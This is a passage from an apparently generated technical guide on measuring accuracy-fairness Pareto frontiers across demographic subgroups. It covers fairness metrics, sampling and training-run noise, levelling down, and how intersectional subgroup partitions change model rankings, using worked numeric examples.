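# Measuring accuracy-fairness Pareto frontiers across demographic subgroups: how the subgroup split and test-set size change model rankings, and what to report

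## What an accuracy-fairness frontier is and why two evaluators can draw it differently

An accuracy-fairness frontier compares classifiers on how often they are right overall and how unequally they perform across different groups of people. A classifier is on the frontier if no other classifier in the comparison does at least as well on both measures and better on at least one. Researchers and auditors use the frontier because the most accurate classifier is often not the fairest, and a ranking by accuracy alone would hide this. Two evaluators can draw different frontiers for the same classifiers, mostly because they use different definitions or sample sizes.

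### Classifiers and their scores

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to a case based on recorded facts about it. A bank's classifier might use an applicant's income and credit history to predict "will repay" or "will default". Most classifiers compute a score, typically an estimate of the probability that the positive label is correct, and assign that label when the score is above a cut-off called the decision threshold. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, shows that a threshold of 1/2 gives the fewest errors when the score is the true probability. A bank that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan would want a higher threshold.

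Suppose 100 people apply for a loan, of whom 80 would repay and 20 would not. The classifier approves 72 of the 80 and 6 of the 20. Its accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right, is (72 + 14)/100 = 0.86. Its true-positive rate, the share of repayers it approves, is 72/80 = 0.90, and its false-positive rate, the share of defaulters it approves, is 6/20 = 0.30. If the bank raises the threshold, both rates fall or stay the same, while accuracy may rise or fall. Accuracy alone can also mislead. A rule that always predicts "no traffic death next year" is right about nearly everyone but useless, because it never identifies anyone who will die.

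Developers normally split their data into three parts: a training set to fit the classifier, a validation set to choose settings such as the threshold, and a held-out test set to score the final classifier. Scores on examples used for fitting or tuning tend to overstate performance on new data, so the numbers on a frontier should come from the test set.

One invented example will serve from here on. Everyone in the population belongs to one of four equally common cells, a cell being a subgroup formed by crossing two or more attributes, here sex and age. Three classifiers have these true accuracies:

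| Classifier | Younger women | Older women | Younger men | Older men | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Because the cells are equally common, overall accuracy is the plain average of the four cell accuracies. For A that is (0.92 + 0.76 + 0.76 + 0.92)/4 = 0.84.

### Dominance and the frontier

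One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and fairness and better on at least one. The frontier of a set consists of the classifiers that no other classifier in the set dominates.

An accuracy-fairness chart plots accuracy on the horizontal axis and unfairness on the vertical axis, so the best position is the bottom right corner. Suppose classifier P has accuracy 0.90 and unfairness 0.12, Q has 0.87 and 0.05, R has 0.85 and 0.08, and S has 0.80 and 0.02. R is to the left of Q and above it, so it is both less accurate and less fair. Q therefore dominates R, and nobody has a reason to use R. Choosing among P, Q and S means deciding how much accuracy a given gain in fairness is worth.

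Little, Weylandt and Allen (2022), in *To the Fairness Frontier and Beyond*, give a quick procedure for finding the frontier of any finite set. It sorts the classifiers from fairest to least fair, then goes down the list and keeps each one only if it is more accurate than all those kept so far. Here S, Q and P stay, and R drops out. The remaining classifiers form a staircase when joined. Someone who will tolerate an unfairness of 0.10 gets Q, with an accuracy of 0.87, and so does someone who stops at 0.05, because the set contains nothing better in between.

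Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, define dominance differently, using three quantities: the error in each of two groups and the difference between those errors. If the groups are the same size, a model with error rates of 0.12 and 0.14 has a lower overall error than one with 0.10 and 0.20 (0.13 against 0.15) and a smaller difference (0.02 against 0.10), so it dominates on a two-score chart. But it has a higher error for the first group, so neither model dominates under the three-quantity rule. Dominance is harder to achieve under this rule, so its frontier includes every model on the two-score frontier and sometimes more. The chapters that follow use the two-score definition.

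In the running example, C has the highest overall accuracy, so neither A nor B can dominate it, and C is on the frontier whatever measure of unfairness the evaluator picks. A is on the frontier only if it is strictly fairer than C, and B only if it is strictly fairer than both A and C. Whether either model meets its condition depends on how the evaluator defines fairness and which subgroups they compare.

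The simplest use of a frontier is to choose a model. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, train neural networks ranging from accurate but unfair to fair but inaccurate, discard the dominated ones on a test set, and let a practitioner or regulator choose from the rest. ("Pareto front" is the general name in optimisation for a set of this kind.) Researchers also use frontiers to compare methods for making classifiers fairer. Most such methods have a setting that trades accuracy for fairness, and Little and colleagues point out that results at one setting do not show which method is better. Frontiers are also used in auditing. In a discrimination case, a court may ask whether the decision-maker could have reached the same goal with less inequality, which lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, connect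 that legal question to the frontier, since a system well inside it has such an alternative, at least in principle.

### True scores and measured scores

We can choose the true accuracies in an invented example, but a real evaluator never observes them. The population frontier is based on true scores, which are the scores classifiers would get if tested on everyone in the population. The measured frontier is computed from a finite test set and is the only one a real evaluator can plot.

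How far a measured accuracy is likely to stray from the true one is a matter of elementary statistics. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger unseen population. If a classifier's true accuracy is p and the test set has n independent examples, the measured accuracy varies from one test set to the next with a standard deviation of

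√(p(1 − p)/n),

known as the standard error. In practice the evaluator puts the measured accuracy in place of p. A range of 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured value gives the usual 95% confidence interval.

For classifier A and a test set of 1,000 people, the standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16/1,000), or about 0.012, and the interval extends 2.3 percentage points either way. B and C are only 2 points apart. If A and C make their mistakes independently of each other, A will score higher than C in roughly one such test in four, although C is truly better. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. Likewise, a subgroup with 250 of the 1,000 people has about twice the standard error of the full set. Evaluators compute unfairness from subgroup scores, so a point on the chart is usually less certain in the fairness direction than in the accuracy direction.

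The formula also holds only if the examples are independent. Miller describes a reading test in which many questions share one passage, where the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. A hospital test set with several records per patient has the same problem.

Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, show how this noise can affect a whole curve. They scored one trained model, which had an adjustable trade-off setting, on two different test samples from COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants. For accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66, one curve showed clearly more unfairness than the other. A reader comparing the two would have concluded that one method was worse, even though both curves came from the same model.

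### Four things that move a point

Evaluators can part ways over the unfairness measure, the partition, the test sample and the training run.

To measure unfairness, an evaluator has to decide which rate to compute in each subgroup and how to turn the rates into one number, such as the gap between the best-served and worst-served subgroups or the accuracy of the worst-served one alone. Error rates of 2% and 4% have a smaller difference than error rates of 20% and 25% but a larger ratio, so which pair counts as more unequal depends on whether the evaluator subtracts or divides. *Algorithm Design* (2021), an economic analysis of the frontier, proves that moving from differences to ratios can change which point is the fairest. Wilms and Heitz consider every possible decision rule and find that the frontier's location depends on the population, the fairness score, and what the decision-maker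 and the people affected stand to gain or lose, but not on the type of algorithm.

A *partition* divides the test population into subgroups that do not overlap, such as by sex, by age or by both. *Classification* notes that the choice of sensitive attributes determines which groups an investigation highlights. A finer partition can also change the size of the measured difference between groups. *Intersectional Divergence* (2025) reports a case where the racial difference in prediction errors was larger among men, and also among women, than in the combined figures, so an evaluator who looked only at race would have understated it for both.

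Two evaluators who use the same measure and subgroup split but test on different people will get different numbers, as happened with the two COMPAS curves.

Training a neural network involves chance, such as the order of the training examples, so repeating the same recipe gives a slightly different classifier. Overall performance often changes only trivially between runs, but fairness can vary more. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network 50 times to predict income from census records. Overall performance barely moved, while the difference between men and women in true- and false-positive rates ranged widely. Reshuffling the training examples alone produced about as much spread as varying every source of randomness, and changing only the network's starting weights produced little. *Statistical Guarantees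 in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar pattern on many datasets, with models scored on the full population, so test sampling cannot explain it.

Work on speech recognition separates the two kinds of chance most clearly. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained one system with six random seeds, the numbers that fix the shuffling. On a standard held-out test, the six runs differed by 0.04 percentage points in word error rate. For Black speakers in another test set, they differed by 4.68 points, while the interval from test sampling was 1.76 points. The researchers then enlarged a test of accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. The uncertainty from sampling shrank ninefold, but the spread between seeds hardly changed, so a bigger test set does not remove this kind of variation. In the accent test, the seeds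 with the largest disparities also tended to be worse overall, so the spread there does not reflect fairness alone. With more varied training data, the effect weakened on most attributes.

Two evaluators who use different measures or subgroup partitions are answering different questions, so they may both be right, and more data will not make their frontiers agree. The test sample and the training run add noise, which more data or more runs can reduce. Retraining also changes the model's true position on the accuracy-fairness plot, not just the estimate of it. A bank deploying one particular trained classifier can ignore this variation between runs, but someone claiming that a training *method* is fairer has to account for it.

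*Same Model, Different People* (2026) treats the numerical conditions under which a computer runs a model as another source of changed audit verdicts. It varies only those conditions and keeps the fitted model, the analyst's choices and the records fixed. It also cites earlier work in which evaluation choices alone gave one model very different fairness scores, so an interested party could pick the most favorable one.

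### When the trade-off lies in the models

A measured frontier covers only the classifiers that were trained. If all of them are weak, a better one may beat them on both accuracy and fairness. A frontier on which accuracy falls as fairness improves therefore does not by itself show that fairness requires giving up accuracy. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) criticizes the field for tending to accept this trade-off as fact, whatever the metrics.

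Property taxes in the United States seem to be such a case. Local assessors estimate what houses are worth, and their errors tend to overcharge the owners of cheap houses. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) used 26 million sales to simulate better assessments. Adding information about the property usually made the estimates more accurate, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. That figure does not carry over directly to demographic groups, because the study measured fairness between cheap and expensive houses. But accuracy and fairness between demographic groups can also rise together when a model is far from the frontier, and if the two aims do not conflict at all, the frontier is a single point.

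Distinguishing a weak method from a real limit requires an estimate of the best that any classifier could do. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, build one from the probability c that each person's true label is positive. The best guess for that person is still wrong with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller, and the average of these probabilities over everyone is the lowest achievable error. A fairness requirement pushes the two groups' decision thresholds away from 1/2, which lowers accuracy. Calculating this loss at each level of fairness traces the best attainable curve, and the gap between that curve and a method's own is how much the method could improve.

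Even that curve is a limit only for the data as recorded. Richer information about each person changes the probabilities and can lower the floor. The labels may also be biased, as when past arrests stand in for past crimes. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) prove that ideal distributions always exist on which a classifier can be both optimally fair and optimally accurate. They also prove that the same classifier can show a trade-off when an evaluator scores it against the biased records.

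## Choosing the unfairness measure

An unfairness measure consists of a base metric, which the evaluator computes within each subgroup, and a rule for combining the subgroup scores.

### The score inside each subgroup

Let Ŷ be the classifier's prediction, Y the true label and G the subgroup, with 1 standing for the positive label, such as "will repay". Demographic parity requires every subgroup to receive positive predictions at the same rate. The demographic parity difference measures how far a classifier is from this:

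max P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) − min P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g),

where the maximum and minimum run over all subgroups g. The true label does not appear in the formula, so a classifier can fail without making a single mistake. If 80% of younger applicants and 60% of older ones would repay, a classifier that is always right approves them at those rates and has a difference of 0.20.

Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates, and its difference is the gap between them:

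max P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g) − min P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g).

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines this condition and a stricter one, equalized odds, under which the prediction carries no information about the subgroup once the true label is known. With two labels, this means that both the true-positive rates and the false-positive rates must match. The equalized odds difference is usually the larger of the two gaps,

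max(true-positive-rate gap, false-positive-rate gap),

though some evaluators average them. A classifier that is always right satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized odds.

Accuracy, P(Ŷ = Y | G = g), can also be the base metric, and the running example uses it.

### From many scores to one number

Suppose a developer trains a new classifier, D, with an accuracy of 0.80 for both younger and older people. C scores 0.88 for younger people and 0.82 for older people. The table applies six rules to both classifiers. In the formulas, m_g is the score in subgroup g, p_g is that subgroup's share of the population, K is the number of subgroups, m̄ is the unweighted average of the subgroup scores, m is the score on the whole population, and abs( ) is the absolute value.

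| Rule | Formula | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | min m_g | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Gap | max m_g − min m_g | 0.06 | 0 |
| Ratio | min m_g / max m_g | 0.93 | 1 |
| Mean absolute deviation | (1/K) Σ abs(m_g − m̄) | 0.03 | 0 |
| Variance | (1/K) Σ (m_g − m̄)² | 0.0009 | 0 |
| Size-weighted deviation | max of p_g × abs(m_g − m) | 0.015 | 0 |

Higher values are better for worst-group accuracy and the ratio, and lower values are better for the other measures. To put worst-group accuracy on a chart with unfairness on the vertical axis, an evaluator can plot the worst group's error rate.

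With two subgroups of equal size, the gap, the mean absolute deviation and the variance always rank classifiers the same way, but with more subgroups they can disagree. For example, if one classifier scores 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80 in four subgroups and another scores 0.90, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.81, the second has the smaller gap (0.09 against 0.10) but the larger mean absolute deviation (0.045 against 0.0375) and the larger variance. This is because the gap depends only on the highest and lowest scores, while the other two measures use every subgroup's score. Small subgroups also tend to inflate the measured gap.

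The ratio, unlike the gap, depends on whether the evaluator counts errors or successes. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) examines a classifier that predicts who passed the bar exam. It wrongly predicted failure for 0.2% of the Asian women who passed and 6.5% of the Black men who passed. The ratio of those error rates is 0.036, which suggests a severe disparity. The corresponding true-positive rates are 0.998 and 0.935, and their ratio is 0.94. That would easily satisfy the four-fifths rule, an American guideline under which one group's pass rate should be more than 80% of another's. The gap between the two groups is 0.063 for both error rates and true-positive rates.

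The size-weighted rule comes from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* by Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), who wanted to check a classifier on a huge number of subgroups. They defined it for selection rates and false-positive rates. In the table, it is also applied to accuracy. A classifier passes if no subgroup's weighted deviation exceeds a chosen tolerance. For selection rates, the weight is the subgroup's share of the population. If a subgroup makes up 1% of the population and its selection rate is 0.20 below the overall rate, the shortfall counts as 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, the same as a shortfall of 0.004 in half the population. In a population of 1,000, either shortfall means two fewer approvals than the subgroup would get at the overall rate. For false-positive rates, the weight is the share of the population that belongs to the subgroup and has a negative true label. If half the small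 subgroup has a negative label, a deviation of 0.20 counts as only 0.001.

Kearns and colleagues weight deviations by subgroup size because nobody can estimate rates reliably in tiny subgroups. But no deviation can exceed 1, so with a tolerance of 0.01 a classifier could reject every member of a 1% subgroup and still pass. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) use the measure in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* but concede that neglecting small subgroups makes such methods inadequate for dealing with intersectional bias.

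They also relate the size-weighted deviation to another measure, the difference between a subgroup's share of the approved and its share of the rejected. They prove that this difference equals the size-weighted deviation divided by the product of the overall approval and rejection rates. For any one classifier, the same subgroup is therefore worst on both measures, but the measures can rank two classifiers differently. A classifier that approves half of all applicants and has a weighted deviation of 0.010 scores 0.04 on the other measure, while one that approves a tenth and has a weighted deviation of 0.005 scores 0.056.

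### Levelling down

C has an overall accuracy of 0.85 and D has 0.80. D is fairer by the gap, so both models are on the frontier of this pair. C also has the higher worst-group accuracy, so it dominates D under that measure. The two measures give different results because D is equally accurate for both age groups but less accurate than C on each.

For two subgroups of equal size,

worst-group accuracy = overall accuracy − gap/2.

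Narrowing the gap therefore helps the worse-served group only if overall accuracy falls by less than half the narrowing. D removes a gap of 0.06, so its overall accuracy would have to fall by less than 0.03 to help that group, but it falls by 0.05. If the evaluator had also included B, which scores 0.83 for both ages, B would dominate D under either measure, which a frontier drawn from C and D alone doesn't show.

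Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this kind of equality levelling down. Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can flag more borderline Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. A gap may remain when the false alarms become unacceptable. The developers can close it by missing more cancers in white patients, but this helps no Black patient.

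Many fairness methods tend towards levelling down because they select the most accurate classifier that meets an equality requirement. Changing the most uncertain predictions loses the least accuracy, because the classifier is almost as likely to be wrong as right about them. Changing some of these to positive in the worse-served group and some to negative in the other usually loses less accuracy than closing the whole gap through changes in the worse-served group alone. When Mittelstadt and colleagues used Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit, to equalise true-positive rates on census income data, the rate rose for women and fell for men. They accept that this alone does not prove levelling down, since the men's loss may have been necessary for the women's gain. They also cite tests of computer-vision methods, most of which narrowed the gap by lowering the average true-positive rate in every group.

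*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) gives a medical example in which constraining the model narrowed a 13-point AUC gap between younger and older patients but lowered performance for both. AUC measures how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones. Something similar happened in advertising after a legal settlement led Meta to even out which groups saw certain ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system reduced the variance that the settlement targeted but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities such as jobs.

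Demographic parity can do harm even when it gives a disadvantaged group more of a supposedly good outcome. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a medical case where equalising the share of patients treated means treating more people in the minority group and fewer in the majority. Some of the minority patients treated suffer side effects, and both groups could end up worse off.

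In moral philosophy, the levelling down objection challenges the view that equality is good in itself. If that view is right, blinding everyone who can see would make the world better in one respect, although it would help no blind person. Many people find this absurd and conclude that equality matters only when it benefits someone. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts the implication and attacks the principle behind the objection, which is that an outcome cannot be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. Suppose sinners came to fare far better than saints, while saints fared no worse than before. Temkin thinks this outcome would be less just, and in that respect worse, even though nobody had lost anything. He thinks undeserved inequality can be bad in the same way. He does not conclude that we should blind anyone, because equality is only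 one of the things that matter.

Parfit (2012) thinks a moral theory has to be right about which facts can make an outcome better, so it is not enough to answer that levelling down is worse overall. If everyone going blind would not be good in any way, a theory that implies it would be is mistaken.

A frontier drawn with the gap fits Temkin's position fairly well. D is on it because D is better in one respect, but nobody has to choose D, and the accuracy axis shows how much accuracy was lost to achieve equality. Those who see no value in equality that helps nobody would rather exclude D from the start, and using worst-group accuracy does that. But that measure ignores the gap, so a classifier that scored 0.99 for younger people and 0.82 for older people would dominate C, even though the gap would grow from 0.06 to 0.17.

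*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) adds the stricter condition that no group may do worse than it did under a baseline model. With C as the baseline, both B and D fail. B is five points less accurate than C for younger people and one point more accurate for older people, yet both models are on the frontier under worst-group accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose a floor, such as a true-positive rate of at least 0.85 in every subgroup. A floor allows subgroups to differ above it and does not treat any existing model as the baseline.

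### Gaps that come from the population

A gap does not by itself show that something is wrong with the classifier. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will generally score differently across subgroups when their populations differ. (A disaggregated evaluation is one that reports a score for each subgroup.)

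C's accuracy gap by age could arise because older people have more hard cases. Suppose the best possible prediction from the recorded facts is right for 94% of clear cases and 64% of hard ones, whatever the person's age. If 80% of younger people's cases are clear, their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.88. If only 60% of older people's cases are clear, theirs is 0.82. No classifier using the same facts can do better for older people, so the gap will close only if someone collects better information or predictions for younger people become less accurate.

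Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison to separate such differences from others. The evaluator chooses a control variable, which can be the inputs, the true label or the model's score, and reweights the whole test population until its mix on that variable matches the subgroup's. The comparison is then

T_g = score in subgroup g − score in the reweighted population.

In the example, 70% of all cases are clear and the overall accuracy is 0.85, which is 3 points above the accuracy for older people. Reweighting the population to older people's mix of 60% clear and 40% hard cases lowers the overall accuracy to 0.82, so T is zero and the mix of cases accounts for the whole difference.

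For a model that does not use subgroup membership, the control variable that should bring T to zero depends on how the subgroups differ. If the subgroups have different inputs but the same inputs predict the label equally well in each, it should be the inputs. If the subgroups differ only in how common the positive label is, and people with the same label have similar inputs, it should be the true label. For the best possible model that does use subgroup membership, controlling for the score should bring T to zero.

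If a difference remains after controlling for the inputs, and the model does not use subgroup membership, then the relationship between the inputs and the label differs across subgroups. Adding membership or some missing fact as an input could improve the predictions. If a difference remains after controlling for the score, the same score means a different level of risk in different subgroups. Pfohl and colleagues tried this on American census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. The inputs explained much of the difference when the task was to predict income, but much less when it was to predict public health insurance. In the insurance task, adding race or ethnicity as an input improved predictions for nearly all subgroups.

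A T of zero does not show that a model is fair. Suppose a poor classifier matches C on clear cases but guesses at random on hard ones. Its accuracy is 0.85 for younger people and 0.76 for older people, so the gap is about 9 points, 3 more than necessary. T is still zero because the classifier is equally bad at hard cases for both age groups. The comparison also assumes that the test data represent the people on whom the model will be used, and that the labels are right. Even when the population fully explains a gap, older people still get more wrong decisions, and retraining on the same facts is unlikely to help them.

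### When the positive label is rare

A classifier that labels everyone healthy can be accurate and look fair, yet be useless. If a disease affects 1% of younger people and 3% of older people, the classifier's accuracy is 0.99 for the younger group and 0.97 for the older group, so the accuracy gap is only 0.02 and the worst-group accuracy is 0.97.

Balanced accuracy avoids this by giving the two labels equal weight:

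balanced accuracy = (true-positive rate + true-negative rate)/2,

where the true-negative rate is the share of actual negatives that the classifier gets right. The classifier that calls everyone healthy scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.50 in both age groups, no better than a coin toss. Němeček and colleagues train their classifiers on an equivalent quantity, dividing each error by the number of examples with the same true label, so one missed case costs much more than one false alarm when the disease is rare.

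Two groups can have the same balanced accuracy but different rates of missed disease and false alarms. Suppose the true-positive and true-negative rates are 0.90 and 0.70 for younger people, and 0.70 and 0.90 for older people. Both groups have a balanced accuracy of 0.80, so the gap is zero, but the model misses disease three times as often in older people and raises false alarms three times as often in younger people. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that two groups can also have equal plain accuracy while one gets too little treatment and the other too much.

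A per-group error plot shows the difference, with the share of positives missed on the horizontal axis, the share of negatives wrongly flagged on the vertical axis, and one point for each subgroup. Younger people are at (0.10, 0.30) and older people at (0.30, 0.10). Points close together mean similar errors, and points close to the origin mean few errors. The equalized odds difference is the largest horizontal or vertical distance between any two points, here 0.20. The classifier that calls everyone healthy would put both groups at (1, 0), giving a difference of 0 even though it misses every case. When the disease is rare, the missed-case rate depends on very few people, so the points' horizontal positions are uncertain.

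### Matching the measure to the harm

The base metric should measure how often the harm happens among the people who can suffer it. A screening test should be judged by its true-positive rate, because only sick people can receive a false all-clear. For a fraud detector, the right metric is the false-positive rate, since only honest customers can be falsely accused of fraud.

The rule for combining subgroup scores depends on whether people compete for the good in question. One patient's correct diagnosis takes nothing from another patient, so lowering one group's accuracy for the sake of equality (levelling down) harms that group and helps no one. The better rule there is the worst-group score or a minimum score for every group. When people compete for a scarce good, one group's advantage can be another's disadvantage, and the gap or ratio between groups measures that directly. Mittelstadt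 and colleagues accept some levelling down in such cases. Their example is college sport, where many colleges could not afford to fund every programme at the level of prestigious men's programmes.

| Harm | Base metric | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A sick person gets a false all-clear | True-positive rate | Worst group, or a floor |
| An honest customer is accused of fraud | False-positive rate | Worst group, or a ceiling |
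| A qualified applicant loses one of a few interviews | True-positive rate | Gap |
| A group rarely sees job ads | Selection rate | Gap or ratio, next to the total number of views |

The size-weighted deviation suits a search through thousands of subgroups for problems that affect many people, but an evaluator who uses it should also report the worst-group score so that small subgroups are not overlooked. The evaluator should choose the measure before seeing any scores, so that they can't pick whichever one makes the results look best.

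## Choosing the subgroup partition and checking whether the ranking survives it

Three evaluators compare models A, B and C on overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy. One divides people by sex, one by age, and one by both. They know the true scores, so sampling error doesn't affect their comparisons.

| Partition | Subgroup | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
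| Sex | Men | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Age | Younger people | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Age | Older people | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Sex and age | Younger women | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Sex and age | Older women | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Sex and age | Younger men | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Sex and age | Older men | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Overall accuracy (0.84 for A, 0.83 for B and 0.85 for C) does not depend on the grouping. Worst-group accuracy does, and so does the frontier:

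| Partition | Worst group, A | Worst group, B | Worst group, C | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | C |
| Age | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | A and C |
| Sex and age | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.82 | B and C |

With the sex split, C is best on both scores, so it dominates A and B. With the age split, C's worst-group accuracy is 0.82, for older people. This is below A's 0.84, so A joins C on the frontier, but B stays off because A beats it on both scores. In the crossed cells, A's accuracy is 0.76 for older women and for younger men. C now dominates A, and B joins C on the frontier because B has the highest worst-group accuracy. Using the gap instead of worst-group accuracy gives the same three frontiers.

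Model A looks fair by sex and by age because each of those groups contains one cell where A performs well and one where it performs badly, and the two average to 0.84. Kearns and colleagues call this pattern fairness gerrymandering.

### Why a finer partition never looks better

Suppose an evaluator splits a subgroup g into parts, and let w_h be the share of g's members who are in part h. The accuracy in g is the weighted average of the accuracies in its parts:

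m_g = Σ w_h m_h, with Σ w_h = 1.

A subgroup's accuracy is the weighted average of its parts' accuracies, so at least one part scores no higher than the whole subgroup. Splitting subgroups can therefore only lower true worst-group accuracy or leave it unchanged. By the same reasoning, best-group accuracy can only rise or stay the same, so the gap between the two cannot shrink. On a finite test set, noise in the smaller subgroups adds to the drop in measured worst-group accuracy.

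The proof works for any score that is a weighted average of the scores in the parts. For the true-positive rate, each part's weight is its share of the people in g who have a positive label. The proof does not work for balanced accuracy, which averages two rates that have different weights. In the earlier disease example, both age groups had a balanced accuracy of 0.80, with true-positive and true-negative rates of 0.90 and 0.70 for younger people and the reverse for older people. If 90% of the sick people are older and 90% of the healthy people are younger, both rates are 0.72 in the whole population, and so is the balanced accuracy. Splitting by age then raises the lowest score from 0.72 to 0.80. The proof also assumes that the evaluator scores every part, since leaving out small parts may leave out the one with the lowest score.

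Two classifiers swap places when the leader's worst-group accuracy falls further than its rival's by more than the original lead. When the evaluator moves from age to the crossed cells, A's worst-group accuracy falls by 0.08 and the other two classifiers' does not fall. A had led C by only 0.02, so C now ranks above A. The proof does not cover how scores change between sex and age, because neither partition is a finer version of the other.

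Floors are easier to handle because a classifier that reaches 0.80 in every crossed cell also reaches 0.80 in every subgroup that combines those cells. An evaluator who has enough data therefore needs to check only the finest partition. B and C reach 0.80 in every cell, but A would pass by sex and by age and fail in the cells.

### Two groups, several groups or crossed groups

Most evaluators choose among four formats. A binary format has two groups, often "advantaged" and "disadvantaged", and a categorical format has several, such as five racial groups. With a parallel format, evaluators score the groups for each attribute separately, such as sex and then age, and take the worst result from any of them. With a crossed format, they score every combination of the attributes. In the running example, the parallel format gives the same worst-group accuracies as age alone and misses A's 0.76.

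Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, measured how much the format matters. They tested ten fairness methods on several tasks, including one that uses American census records of 1.1 million people to predict who has public health insurance. Their measure of unfairness is the largest relative deviation from the overall rate,

max over g of abs(rate in g / overall rate − 1).

These are the results for one ordinary model, trained without any fairness method:

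| Condition | Binary | Parallel | Crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.046 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.021 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The same model therefore misses demographic parity by about 5% or by nearly half, depending on whether the groups are parallel or crossed. The crossed figure can never be lower than the parallel one, for the same reason that worst-group accuracy cannot rise when groups are split further. Defrance and colleagues split age into only two groups because many of the methods could not handle more, and finer age groups could have raised the crossed figures.

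The format also changed which methods looked good. In the binary format, label flipping, which changes some of the training labels, met all three of the study's limits on unfairness for both conditions, with no loss of AUC. In the parallel format it met none of them. A method that adds a penalty for unfairness during training met the limits in every format without losing AUC. The comparison was not entirely even, because the penalty method can handle several attributes side by side and label flipping cannot. An evaluator should therefore report both the groups each method was trained to protect and the groups used for scoring.

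In some places, the law settles part of the choice. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, requires auditors to report results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two crossed, along with the number of people whose category is unknown (Tomar, 2025, *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*). A known harm can also settle the choice. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" because race discrimination law and sex discrimination law, applied separately, had failed to capture discrimination against Black women. If that is the harm at issue, separate results by race and by sex are not enough. A two-group split makes sense when the complaint concerns only two groups, or when the data record nothing finer.

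A gain on one attribute can hide a loss in the crossed cells. Tomar audited four census prediction tasks, with 28 ways of dividing the data into training and test sets and five random seeds for each. In 31,154 cases, a fairness method narrowed the race gap or the sex gap by at least one percentage point. In 69.9% of those cases, the method also widened the crossed gap by at least one point or lowered accuracy in the worst cell by at least half a point.

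That figure should be compared with a baseline of 55.0%, the rate at which the same pattern appeared when Tomar compared runs of one ordinary model that differed only in their seeds. A method that sets a separate decision threshold for each group accounted for almost all of the excess, with a rate of 94.2%. The other methods together had a rate of 46.9%, below the baseline. The threshold method also lost 13.3 points of accuracy on average, so few of its runs would have passed an audit that considered accuracy. Among those within one point of the ordinary model's accuracy, the rate was 61.7%, with a confidence interval that included 55.0%.

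A single-attribute report can easily miss a loss in a crossed cell, but most such losses in these audits were no more common than rerunning the model would produce. Runs that differed only in their seeds also had different worst cells 58.4% of the time.

### Merging groups, cutting ages and filling in labels

Evaluators often merge small categories to get a usable sample. A merged group's score is an average weighted toward its largest subgroup, so it can hide a poor score for a smaller one. For example, "Asian Pacific Islander" includes Hmong, Japanese, Cambodian and Indian people. The term dates from the late 1960s, when activists wanted to unite disparate groups.

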